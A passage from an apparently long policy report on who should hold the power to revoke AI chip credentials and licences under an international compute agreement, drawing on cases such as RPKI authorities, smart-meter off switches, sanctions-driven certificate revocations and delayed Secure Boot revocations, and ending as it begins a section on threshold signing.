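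In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements.

Under the Act, companies would receive the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The group says a software update would be enough to locate a chip to within about 50 miles, and that the update could not slow or disable the chip.

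The Action Fund also quotes a clause that prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) The Fund says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause only stops BIS from using the Act to demand one. Nvidia could still build one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in another law. The clause might also change, since congressional leaders had not yet released the defence bill when Faisal reported on 4 December.

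### China's questions about the H20

In 2025, Chinese officials were already worried that AI chips could be shut down remotely. On 31 July that year, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip and to supply supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was mature.

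Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. Within a week, it published a statement against kill switches, largely in response to Americans who wanted them in exported chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

There is no public evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch, but China could not easily confirm for itself that the chip had none. Ruling one out would mean examining billions of transistors and all of the firmware, and even a clean result would cover only the version inspected. Nvidia signs the firmware, so it could add new restrictions in an update. An owner who refused all updates would avoid that risk but miss security fixes.

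The dispute arose over chips that had no operating licences, when the Chip Security Act was only a bill. If chips could be shut down remotely, a host state would have much stronger reasons for concern, and a denial from the maker would reassure it less.

### The case for leaving revocation with the maker

The chip's maker can act faster than anyone else because it holds the keys and runs the status service. If a thief copied chip 4471's device key, Nvidia could revoke the certificate before a committee of governments could meet.

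Nvidia also understands its own products. Its diagnostic tools can repair some GPUs of the H100's generation by burning fuses that permanently turn off faulty memory channels. The repaired GPUs work normally, but older drivers did not recognise the change, so the GPUs failed attestation with errors about mismatched measurements. Nvidia explained that the repair caused these failures, not a security vulnerability. Officials who saw only the error messages might have suspected tampering and revoked the credentials of working chips.

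Everyone would also know whom to blame for a bad decision. A chipmaker that revoked credentials without good reason would lose sales to competitors, which gives customers some protection.

However, the same commercial interest discourages justified revocations. If a thief stole a factory's intermediate key, revoking it could invalidate the credentials of thousands of genuine chips because of the maker's own security lapse. The maker would have to tell the chips' owners, some of whom would want replacements or compensation, so it would be tempted to delay by prolonging its investigation. Chip companies also profit from sales to smugglers, at least in the short run. The Action Fund quotes the White House adviser David Sacks saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable".

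Google designs AI chips largely for its own data centres, so if makers controlled revocation, Google would be policing itself. Huawei is subject to Chinese law, and the US government is unlikely to accept Huawei's judgement on whether its own chips are compromised.

A maker also lacks the authority to decide that a state has broken an agreement, though it can tell that a key has been copied if the same identity turns up in two places. The maker could be limited to revoking credentials for technical reasons, with breaches left to someone else, but it would still have to obey its own government. Unless the agreement or the design of the chips protected the maker from such orders, its home state would in practice hold much of the power to revoke.

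### The case for the home state

Openly giving the home state the power to revoke credentials would at least make clear who was responsible. Because states rather than companies sign treaties, a host state could bring a complaint about a wrongful revocation against the government that ordered it. The home state can also bind all the chipmakers in its territory at once, as the Commerce Department did with Nvidia and AMD in April 2025.

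Governments can find out things that a chip maker cannot. A customer with a genuine address and a clean record may also have a front company in another country. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and follow shipments, and the police can arrest a thief and recover a stolen key. If the compromise is part of a smuggling operation, the home state will probably learn more about it than Nvidia can through its status service.

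Democratic home states also have courts and legislatures that can restrain officials. On the day Scott approved the Chip Security Act, senators questioned Huang at a televised hearing, and he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Another bill attached to the defence package would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences.

This argument is good for an American citizen, but less so for a host state. Senators answer to American voters, and the bill would give Congress more opportunities to stop sales to foreigners. A data centre operator in Malaysia may be able to hire American lawyers, but it cannot vote out the officials who revoked its credentials. The best evidence for a revocation may also be secret, and a host state that had lost 200,000 credentials would then have to accept the word of the government that revoked them.

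The US record on exports gives host states reason to doubt that technical evidence alone would decide such cases. Within about two years, the US government restricted the H20, permitted sales of the H200, eased controls on a helpful partner and came close to banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Each decision may have been reasonable as export policy, which can serve national interests, but credentials under an arms-control agreement need to keep working when those interests change. Governments have also used other technologies to cut off access for political reasons.

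Home-state control would also be lopsided. The United States could revoke credentials for American chips everywhere, including in its own data centres, while China could revoke them only for Chinese chips, which are mostly in China. In a dispute, the US government could abuse this power by disabling foreign data centres that relied on American chips, but China could do little to American ones. The arrangement would be weak against breaches by the home state too, because a US laboratory that broke the agreement would face revocation only if its own government ordered it.

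### The case for the host state

Even without a key, a host state already has considerable power over the chips in its territory. Its police can enter a data centre, its courts can order an operator to stop work, and it can have the electricity cut off. The state could go further and issue 4471's operating licence itself.

If the host state issued the licenses, no foreign government could shut down its hospitals and laboratories by withholding a signature. That would make an agreement much easier to join, particularly for countries that import all their AI chips. Licensing by the host state could also work well against private offenders. If a company secretly used rented GPUs for a forbidden training run, the host state might want to stop it as much as anyone, and it would have inspectors nearby.

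A host state that was violating the agreement, or overlooking violations by a profitable data centre, would keep renewing the licences. Other governments could complain, but they would be no better off than if the chips had no licences. Host-state licensing is therefore very good at preventing wrongful revocation by foreigners, but it is almost useless against a breach by the host state. Current equipment would not support it either, because trusted firmware would have to check the host state's signature, and Nvidia signs the firmware on its chips.

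A compromise would be to involve both governments. If chip 4471 needed licences from both the home state and the host state, either government could shut it down by refusing to sign, so the host state would still depend on the home state's approval. If a licence from either one were enough, the home state could no longer shut the chip down alone, but a host state that wanted to cheat could keep it running indefinitely.

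## How could revocation be used against a rival?

Suppose the host state owns 200,000 chips from 4471's factory. Each chip needs a new operating licence every seven days, and the home state's licensing office issues one only if the chip's certificate is valid. If the two governments fell out over something unrelated to AI, the home state could stop the host state's data centres without admitting that it meant to.

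### Five routes and what the victim sees

The home state could openly order the revocation. It would publish a list of revoked certificates, perhaps giving "privilege withdrawn" as the reason, and the chips would stop working over the following week as their licences expired. The host state would know who was responsible and could protest, sue or retaliate. A government responding to a real breach would act the same way, so openness does not show that a revocation is justified, but it does let other states judge whether it is.

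The home state could also claim that a thief has copied the factory's intermediate key, in which case the same list appears with a different reason code. The host state cannot check the claim, but it can compare how quickly owners in different countries get new certificates. After a real theft, the maker wants its customers working again and will certify the genuine chips under a new key if it can. If owners in countries friendly to the home state get new certificates within two days and the host state is still waiting a month later, the claim of theft was probably a pretext.

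The home state could stop a rival's chips without making any claim, by quietly not renewing their licences. The licensing office could blame a fault or ask for a form it had never required before. A week later every chip would have stopped, and the home state would have signed nothing that could be held against it. Web certificates, which prove a website's identity to browsers, also expire on a fixed date. In *Latest News In PKI* (2022), the American issuer DigiCert reported that it had not renewed existing certificates for Russian sites. The host state could ask other countries whether their licences had come on time, but for the first day or two a refusal would look like any other breakdown.

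The maker may also revoke credentials because a court order or sanctions list requires it. Its lawyers might then notify the host state by letter, unless the order forbids this. The maker may also cut off more chips than the law requires, since it would be penalized for cutting off too few, while its customer would bear most of the losses from any excess.

Finally, a third party could steal the key that signs revocations and cancel all 200,000 certificates at the worst moment of a dispute. The signatures would be valid, and the home state would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. Stealing only the key that signs licences would not be enough, because those licences keep chips running.

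### Misbehaving address authorities

Revoking the factory's key would also hurt every other customer with chips from that factory, and their anger might deter the home state from doing it. A study of internet addresses suggests that an authority can often avoid such collateral damage.

Networks on the internet announce to one another which addresses they can deliver traffic to. Without a safeguard, a network can announce someone else's addresses and receive their traffic, which engineers call hijacking. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) guards against this with a chain of certificates. Regional registries certify internet providers for blocks of addresses, and the providers can certify their customers for parts of those blocks. The holder of a block signs an authorisation naming the network that may announce it, and routers can ignore announcements that conflict with these authorisations.

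The RPKI's designers assumed that the certifying authorities could be trusted. Cooper, Heilman and colleagues (2013), in *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities*, asked what would happen if an authority made mistakes, fell to hackers or obeyed a government's order to misbehave. (Danny Cooper, the lead author, is not the Cooper who co-wrote the internet certificate standard.)

In their main example, the American provider Sprint has certified a customer, Continental Broadband, which has signed five authorisations. Sprint wants to invalidate one of them, covering 4,096 addresses. Revoking Continental's certificate would do it, but the other four authorisations would fail too. Sprint has a neater option:

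1. It finds 256 addresses that the target authorisation covers and none of the other four does.
2. It writes a new certificate for Continental that leaves out those 256 addresses.
3. It overwrites the old certificate with the new one.

An authorisation is valid only if the certificate above it covers every address it names, so the target authorisation becomes invalid and the other four stay valid. Sprint has not formally revoked anything, so anyone watching the list of revoked certificates would see no change.

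Sometimes every address in the target also belongs to another authorisation. Sprint would then sign replacements for the bystanders' authorisations before changing the certificate. A careful observer might notice that the replacements carry the wrong issuer's signature. Cooper and colleagues modelled four versions of a fully deployed RPKI, and in all four the regional registries could invalidate at least 41% of authorisations without leaving such traces. These figures are projections, because in 2013 the real system had less than 1% of the authorisations they expected it to have eventually.

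The paper lists seven side effects of the RPKI's design. An authority can take back addresses on its own, for instance over a political disagreement, and the party that loses them has few alternatives because only a holder of the larger block can certify those addresses again. The authority can also delete or overwrite records without announcing a revocation. It can target a customer's customer, as Sprint does in the paper's example, and with more effort it can target those further down the chain.

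The other three side effects can arise from an honest mistake. A new authorisation for a large block can invalidate routes inside it whose holders have not yet signed their own. A missing authorisation can have the same effect as a cancelled one, so a late renewal may take a network offline. A brief fault can also become lasting if a router rejects the route to the server that stores the record needed to make that route valid, because the router then cannot fetch the record.

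Network operators can protect themselves against a misbehaving authority by continuing to use an invalid route when there is no valid one for the same addresses. But this also lets some hijackers' routes through, and Cooper and colleagues found that the policy that best stops hijackers gives the least protection against a misbehaving authority. A data centre's owner would face a similar choice over whether chips without a valid credential should keep running (fail open) or stop (fail closed).

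Sprint's method would not work directly on a chip's certificate, which names one device instead of a range of addresses. An authority that renews licences chip by chip would not need it, because it can refuse to renew one laboratory's licences and still renew those of the hospital next door. The risk of collateral damage therefore protects owners only when the authority has to act on a whole factory or product line.

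Redress is harder to get when the revoking authority is in another country. Cooper and colleagues calculated that the North American registry could invalidate authorisations in Europe and the Middle East, although it answers only to its own member countries. Kent and Ma (2017), in *Adverse Actions by a Certification Authority (CA) or Repository Manager*, examined the RPKI from the victim's side and listed six kinds of harmful action, including deleting a record, withholding a newer version and inserting an unauthorised one. They note that a legally compelled action can be hard to distinguish from a mistake or an attack, except that it takes longer to put right. A host state might likewise have to wait to learn why its data centres had been shut off.

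### Who controls the off switch?

By 2010, the United States and Europe were planning to install hundreds of millions of "smart" electricity meters, each with a remote off switch. Energy companies wanted the switch mainly to move customers who had not paid to a prepayment tariff without visiting their homes. Anderson and Fuloria (2010) warned in *Who controls the off switch?* that an attacker could use these switches to black out a country.

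In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an attacker takes over the central control system for smart meters, orders every meter to cut the supply, and then changes the meters' keys so the energy company cannot switch them on again. Tens of millions of homes lose power, some for weeks, and people die from cold, failed medical equipment, or electrocution while trying to wire around their meters. A follow-up paper, *Smart meter security*, estimated that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house and repair or replace the meters.

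Anderson and Fuloria considered several possible attackers: a hostile state at a time of international tension, terrorists, environmental activists, and criminals demanding a ransom, who might include a former employee. They also worried about misuse by the switch's lawful controllers. In Britain, where the government planned to route all communications with meters through its own system, they imagined officials cutting off electricity to families who missed an energy-saving target.

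Anderson and Fuloria looked for alternatives to giving every household an emergency "on" switch, which would let customers steal electricity. A meter could give fourteen days' notice before switching to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before it took effect. It could also hold a reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours that the customer could release by pressing a button. When electricity was scarce, a company could greatly reduce the need for compulsory switch-offs by raising a household's price tenfold for two hours.

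The remaining remedies concern keys. Each British meter could recognise all six of the country's energy suppliers, so that if one lost its key, another could take over its customers and restore their power. But a thief with the second company's key could use the same mechanism to spread the attack, so Anderson and Fuloria suggest requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to approve a takeover. The regulator's equipment might allow only a few thousand takeovers a day. They also suggest putting a backup key in every meter and keeping the matching signing key offline, perhaps in a bank vault that only a court could open at the regulator's request.

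These remedies would be useful for chips, especially because they make it easier to restore service as well as harder to cut it off. If only the home state can issue licences, a host state that proves a revocation was wrongful still has to ask the home state to reverse it. But an electrician can wire around a dead meter in an emergency, while a secure chip is designed to prevent its owner from bypassing the licence check. Energy companies also answer to a national regulator and courts, whereas no equivalent body has authority over both the home state and the host state.

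### Cut-offs that have already happened

On 8 November 2011, Dutch police ordered RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam association that registers internet addresses for Europe and some neighbouring regions, to freeze the records of four blocks of addresses until 22 March 2012. The order came from a criminal investigation, not a political dispute. The FBI was pursuing suspects in a fraud case called DNSChanger, and a US court wanted to stop anyone from transferring the suspects' addresses. The order affected only the records and did not disconnect the addresses.

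The dispute was over whether the police had the power to give such an order. RIPE NCC obeyed at first, then took legal advice and concluded that the order was not binding. According to the statement reprinted in Senki's *RIPE NCC Responds to the Rove Digital/DNS Changer Re-allocations*, RIPE NCC unlocked the blocks on 10 January 2012, more than two months before the order was due to end. The prosecutor had reserved the right to seize the registry's "administration" without explaining what that meant. RIPE NCC sued the Dutch state to settle whether the police had that power. In February 2013, it learned that the court had dismissed the case as inadmissible on procedural grounds, without examining the legal argument. RIPE NCC decided not to appeal.

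The registry, RIPE NCC, now has stricter rules, set out in *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations from Law Enforcement Authorities* (2026). It changes a registration for the authorities only if they have a binding order, and it challenges orders it considers illegal. It normally tells the members concerned, but EU rules on electronic evidence prevent it from doing so for orders made under those rules. A chip maker could adopt a similar policy, but it would still have to obey a lawful order from its home state, sometimes in secret.

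Russian banks lost web certificates in 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine. According to a thread on a Mozilla security forum, *Russia preparing for MitM* (2022), the issuer Thawte revoked certificates belonging to the banks VTB and Promsvyazbank, and one belonging to Russia's central bank. APNIC's *What’s going on with certificate revocation?* (2022) described the link between the revocations and sanctions as speculation, but Mediazona's *HTTPState* (2026) reports that Thawte and DigiCert were dropping sanctioned customers.

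Most people may not have noticed those revocations. APNIC sent more than 16 million browsers to a test site with a revoked certificate, and only 21% checked whether it had been revoked. Four years later, a larger wave was much more visible. The Japanese issuer GlobalSign began revoking the certificates of sanctioned Russian companies in June 2026, and Meduza's *‘It’s safe, and it won’t affect your device’* (2026) reported that Chrome, Safari and Edge users could not open some Russian sites. By November, according to Kommersant's *У российских сайтов вновь начали отзывать сертификаты безопасности* (2026), GlobalSign and other foreign issuers had revoked 11,000 certificates belonging to 1,300 Russian organisations.

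Issuers disagreed about whether they had to revoke the certificates. Kommersant attributes the revocations to updated requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, a consortium that sets common rules for web certificates. But when several large banks moved from GlobalSign to HARICA, a Greek academic issuer, HARICA at first refused to revoke their certificates. It argued that it had checked only who controlled each website and was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". Mediazona reports that in late July a Greek supervisory body appeared to confirm that the disputed certificates had been revoked. The banks moved to TrustAsia, a Chinese issuer, and within days seven of them had begun using certificates from the Russian government.

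In about seven weeks, the banks went through three foreign issuers and ended up with certificates from their own government. No major foreign browser trusts the government's root key, so users have to install the root themselves. Once installed, it can vouch for any website, including a fake copy of a foreign email service. Mediazona points out that the Russian state already has equipment inside the country's networks that could redirect people to such copies. The revocations therefore moved some banks to a system that makes surveillance easier.

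In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Nayara told the Delhi High Court that it had paid for its licences in full, that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was acting on its own reading of the European rules. Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month, but Nayara had lost them for several days because an American company applied European sanctions to a customer in India.

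In the Russian and Indian cases, private companies cut off particular customers because of sanctions, or apparently because of them. No government stole a key or faked a compromise in any of the cases above. If AI chips depended on licences from their maker, a sanctions list would probably be the most likely route to a wrongful revocation, since the necessary laws and compliance departments already exist.

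### Why the temptation grows in a crisis

The home state gains little by switching off foreign data centres when relations are calm. Revocation becomes valuable when the host state is using its chips to plan military operations, break codes or run an economy that the home state wants to damage. The host state most needs a promise not to abuse revocation in these situations, but they are also when the home state is most likely to break it.

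Fear of losing sales normally discourages a chipmaker from revoking credentials, and the chipmaker would also lobby its government against a cut-off. But in a serious crisis, its home state may be about to ban exports to the rival anyway. Those sales would already be lost, so revocation would cost little more. Customers in other countries would still notice, but the US government has accepted large losses for its own companies before, as when it restricted Nvidia's H20.

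The threat of retaliation deters more if the two states depend on each other. The host state might withhold minerals that the home state's chip factories need, or stop honouring the agreement's limits. But to win other governments' support for retaliating, it has to show who was responsible. An open order makes that clear immediately, while a quiet refusal or a false report of a stolen key might leave other governments arguing for weeks about who was to blame. The threat also deters less once a war has begun and both sides are already doing each other as much harm as they can.

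A host state can protect itself from revocation by replacing its imported chips, but only slowly. The Russian banks could change certificates within days because a certificate is a small file and several issuers were willing to supply one. A chip that accepts licences from one authority cannot simply switch to another, and new chips take years to design and manufacture. Suppose the host state replaces 40,000 of its 200,000 imported chips with its own each year. After three years the home state could still switch off 80,000, and after five years none. Replacement limits how long the home state can use its power, but it also gives a home state that expects a confrontation a reason to revoke early.

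The host state also has reasons to act early. With seven-day licences, it knows that all its imported chips could stop working within a week. If it expects a cut-off, it might use that week for its most important military work or for a training run that the agreement forbids. It might also try to break the chips' protections. The home state could see signs of this and revoke the licences sooner, even if neither government had wanted to move first. Longer licences would reduce the pressure on both sides to act early, but they would also give a state that was violating the agreement more time to use the chips.

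Fear that a rival will revoke credentials can weaken an agreement before anyone has done so. Vipra (2024), in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, argues that remote controls would push China and others to build their own chips, as American export controls already have. Vipra adds that other countries could not verify whether the United States was also making chips without the controls or keeping secret ways around them. In Vipra's view, states need some trust before they can make such an agreement, and the technology cannot supply it.

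Vipra is writing about controls the United States would impose alone, and a host state might accept controls more readily if it helped hold the keys. Still, China's questions to Nvidia about the H20 show that the worry is real. When a state switches to its own chips, the agreement's credentials do not cover them, so even a fully justified revocation cannot stop them.

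## What happens when a real compromise is answered late or not at all?

Notice periods, hearings and second signatures might have prevented Nayara Energy's days without service, but they would also slow the response to a real theft. The harm from this delay depends mainly on which key the thief has.

### What each key is worth to a thief

A thief with chip 4471's device key can impersonate only that chip. A laptop holding the key can report that 4471 is idle in its declared data centre while the real chip works somewhere else. But one hidden chip adds little to a training run. Scher and colleagues estimate in their draft agreement that a single H100 would need more than 30 years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations.

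A single copied key is more useful for stealing secrets than for evading limits on AI development. The owner of a valuable AI model can use attestation to decide which machines may receive it, and a copied key lets an unprotected machine pass that test. Aarne and Petrie note that evading limits would take many compromised chips, but extracting a powerful model might take only one.

Revoking a stolen device key would achieve little if the thief could extract other chips' keys in the same way. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with up-to-date firmware, which allowed them to sign false reports that passed as genuine. Intel and AMD responded that such products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access to a machine. That may satisfy a customer who trusts the data centre's operator, but under a compute agreement the host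 state has physical access to every chip in its territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that insecure AI chips may need to be replaced.

With the factory's intermediate key, the host state could create certificates for 500 smuggled H100s. A licensing office that checked only the signatures would license them all, and together they would reach 10^24 operations in about 22 days.

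A thief with the root key can certify intermediate keys for factories that don't exist, and can certify another each time investigators revoke one. If the same root key is also used to authenticate firmware, the thief can forge that too. The thief might also revoke real factories' keys, and verifiers would then struggle to tell which revocation orders came from the chipmaker.

Where chips need licences to run, the licence-signing key is probably the most dangerous key to lose, because someone who steals it no longer has to deceive anyone. A hidden chip will run on a licence signed by the thief, and no verifier will see a report from it. Other governments might learn of the theft only from an informant, or by noticing that a data centre is using more electricity than it should.

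### How long the thief has

The time for which a thief can use a stolen key has three parts:

- detection, from the theft until someone with a duty to act learns of it;
- decision, from then until the authority signs a revocation or refuses a renewal;
- delivery, from that decision until the chips or verifiers act on it.

Exposure is the sum of the three delays. For a licence, the delivery delay is the time left until the licence expires. If renewal dates are spread evenly, that is half the licence term on average and the full term at worst.

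Suppose the home state notices the 500 false certificates after 20 days, and the licensing office takes another 10 days to agree they are forgeries.

| | 30-day licences | 90-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20 days | 20 days |
| Decision | 10 days | 10 days |
| Delivery, on average | 15 days | 45 days |
| Average exposure | 45 days | 75 days |
| Longest exposure | 60 days | 120 days |
| Operations by 500 H100s over the average exposure | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

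The shorter licence saves 30 days on average and 60 in the worst case. But the chips pass the limit on day 22, eight days before the office decides, so even a licence that expired within an hour of the decision would not have prevented the forbidden run.

If several governments had to agree and took 180 days to do so instead of 10, average exposure would be 215 days with 30-day licences and 245 with 90-day licences. Cutting licence length by two-thirds would then shorten exposure by only about an eighth. Short licences help most when the authority notices a compromise and decides quickly.

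This example assumes the office keeps renewing licences during the argument. If every renewal needed the members' approval, a deadlock would stop the 500 chips as their licences ran out. It could also stop honest owners' chips, so a member could hurt a rival just by withholding its approval.

Expiry offers no protection if the thief has the licence-signing key. The thief can sign a licence that expires in ten years, and the chip will accept it even if the real office refuses to renew. Licences signed before the thief is arrested would remain valid even after the key is recovered.

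The remedy is to make the chips stop trusting the old public key. If that key is stored in firmware, the owner has to install an update, which a host state that benefits from the theft will not want. A deadline after which the old firmware stops working could force the update, provided that the stolen key cannot extend the deadline. If the member states controlled the deadline with separate keys, they could issue firmware with a new licence key and let the old version lapse. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, this would make the thief's licences useless within three months. In Petrie's design, where the public key is part of the circuit, the states would have to replace the chips.

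### Slow detection and slow decisions

Nobody has operated licences like these for AI chips, so the evidence on delay comes from ordinary computers and websites. That evidence suggests 20 days may be an optimistic estimate of how long it takes to notice a compromise.

Most Windows computers have a form of secure boot called Secure Boot. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) describes 11 start-up programs that carried Microsoft's signature and contained flaws about a decade old. An attacker could use any of these programs to get past Secure Boot. Microsoft fixed the problem in July 2026, and TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* (2026) dates it back to 2013. Microsoft had signed the programs itself (its signing key was never stolen), and computers went on accepting them for years.

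Decisions can be slow even when the issuer finds the fault itself and has a firm deadline. DigiCert sometimes confirms that a customer controls a website by asking the customer to add a random value to the site's address records (DigiCert, 2024). In July 2024, it found that it had omitted the required underscore before some of these values. Industry rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the 83,267 affected certificates.

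*Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024) gives DigiCert's timeline. The company warned customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. One of them, Alegeus Technologies, which runs benefits websites for American employers, went to a federal court in Utah. The court temporarily barred the revocation at 19:01 the next day, about three and a half hours before the deadline. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that Alegeus obtained a postponement of up to seven days.

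The court order protected only Alegeus, but 51 minutes later DigiCert decided to give every customer up to 120 hours. Other customers, including some that ran critical infrastructure, had also told it that they could not replace their certificates in time. Some had taken the warning email for a phishing attempt. DigiCert then tried to identify the exceptional cases, but so many customers claimed to be exceptional that the review overwhelmed its staff. It revoked the last of the web certificates on 3 August, about five days after the warning.

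The few extra days probably did little harm, because this was a checking error, not a known theft. If a thief had been using the certificates, the same court order could have protected the thief as well as the customer. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides from an industry meeting in Tokyo, reports that Alegeus argued in court that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, that DigiCert would lose nothing by waiting, and that the mistake was DigiCert's own. The slides add that the court did not receive all the contract documents, and that somebody needed to explain how the public benefits from security controls.

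A compute agreement could face the same difficulty. The owner of a data centre can easily show a judge what a shutdown would cost, while the states that would suffer from a hidden training run may not be represented in court. If the chip maker held the power to revoke, a court in its home state might block a justified revocation for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

Google's Chrome browser team, one of the bodies that decide which issuers browsers trust, told DigiCert that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that the delay alone was not cause for enforcement action. A participant in the discussion on Mozilla's website argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling anyone. That would have met the deadline and left no time for a lawsuit, but thousands of websites would have stopped working properly without warning. Revoking chip licences this way would stop data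 centres that had done nothing wrong.

### Slow delivery

Microsoft's handling of a different Secure Boot flaw shows how long a revocation can take after the issuer decides to act. Attackers were using the flaw to install a bootkit, a malicious program that is hard to detect because it starts before the operating system. According to Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), the company first offered protections on 9 May 2023. It initially tried to block vulnerable start-up programs individually. In April 2024, it switched to revoking the certificate behind all its older start-up programs, which was more reliable but affected far more software.

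More than three years after the first release, the revocation was still off by default. Microsoft had promised at least six months' notice before making it compulsory but had not set a date. Its guidance lists reasons for caution: some virtual machines would not start after the change, some HP computers needed new firmware first, and many recovery disks would stop working. An owner cannot undo the revocation while Secure Boot remains on, even by erasing the disk.

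Attackers have exploited delayed revocation. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (October 2026) reported that intruders in Central Asian diplomatic networks had used start-up components that the computers still trusted because the machines had Microsoft's patches but not its revocations. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (2026) traces the attack to a flaw catalogued in 2022.

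Microsoft may still have been right to wait. The intruders needed administrator access before they could use the flaw, and a compulsory revocation could have stopped ordinary people's computers from starting. An authority over AI chips might likewise have to decide whether to cancel a firmware key on 200,000 chips without knowing how many would restart. It would have fewer chip models to test than Microsoft has computer models, which should make the work quicker. But a host state that is exploiting the flaw would want to keep it open, whereas Microsoft's customers mostly want protection from attackers.

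Such a state could also exploit the delivery period without refusing anything. If an update tightens the rules and owners have 90 days to install it, the state could wait until the last day. Aarne and Petrie point out that once the others had updated, that state alone could break the new rules.

### When the cheat has a veto

It would be even worse if the state behind the compromise could also block the response. Suppose states A, B and C must all sign every firmware update, and A has secretly broken the restrictions on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that A could then refuse to sign the next version and let the chips in B and C lock down at the deadline. A, which already had an advantage from cheating, would then have the only working chips.

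Letting two of the three states extend the current version would keep B's and C's chips running but would not repair the flaw. If B's engineers wrote a fix, it would be a new version and need A's signature. A could refuse on the grounds that B might have hidden a back door in it. B and C could extend the flawed version every three months, but their own chips would stay limited while A's chips bypassed the limits. B and C could not lift those limits without A's signature either.

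B and C would at least see A's refusal and might guess the reason. They could put pressure on A in other ways or start making chips outside the agreement, though that would take years. But A's objection might also be sincere, because a rival could hide a back door in a rushed fix. B and C would need a way to prove that the flaw was real without revealing how to exploit it.

The power to extend an old version creates another opening for a cheat. Suppose any one state can sign an extension. All three agree on stricter rules after a new danger comes to light, and A publicly signs them. A then secretly extends the old version for some of its own data centres, whose chips cannot tell that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies:

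- Require more signatures for an extension. With only three members, however, any two could then threaten to let the third's chips lapse.
- Have chips report which version they are running. A could claim that the chips still on the old version had been lost in transit.
- Keep each state's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

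One argument for keeping the veto is that advanced AI development could affect everyone, so perhaps it should continue only while every major power consents. This argument works only if the chips are hard to break, because a state that has secretly escaped the restrictions can continue without the others' consent.

### A flaw in the mathematics

In all the cases so far, the signature scheme itself remains secure. If someone found a practical way to forge signatures from public keys alone, every device, intermediate, root and licence key that used the scheme would be compromised at once. Dividing a signing key among several states would not help, because the forger would not need their shares.

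AI models have made this possibility less remote. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that one of the company's models had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that an attacker can use it against a weaker version of HAWK to recover secret keys within hours and sign any message they choose. The attack did not affect any production system.

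On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting government secrets, and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

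The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether AI chips use any of them. The NSA also issued guidance for the most sensitive government networks. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to remove several algorithms, including some widely used to sign software, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

The replacements may not stay secure either. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that research by Anthropic left the company somewhat less confident in the long-run security of two post-quantum standards, one of them for signatures. Otto also reports the NSA's advice that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength. A chip maker could follow that advice by leaving room for a second signature scheme, or by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics.

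Revocation could not fix a broken signature scheme, because a forger could sign revocation orders too. The chipmaker would have to build a new chain of credentials, from the root down to every chip, using a different scheme. Chips that check signatures with fixed circuits might not be able to use the new scheme. The NSA warns of "costly hardware replacement" if buyers leave quantum-resistant protection out of new equipment.

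Replacing credentials is slow even when it is planned. Microsoft has had to move Windows computers off Secure Boot certificates that began to expire in June 2026, and machines that missed the change no longer receive some security fixes. Anthropic and OpenAI aim to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

Replacing the keys on AI chips would be much easier if it started early. While the old signature scheme is still secure, a chip can generate a new key and sign it with the old one, which proves that both belong to the same chip. Once signatures can be forged, a signature from the old key no longer proves this, and inspectors might have to visit the data centres and identify the chips by hand.

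## How does threshold signing divide the power to revoke?

Governments that do not trust one another can share a signing key. In threshold signing, any t of n key holders can produce a valid signature, but fewer than t cannot. Suppose five states held shares of the key that signs revocation orders for a batch of chips, with a threshold of three. The chips' home state could revoke a credential only if two other states also signed, and no single state could block a revocation that the other four supported.

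### Splitting a secret

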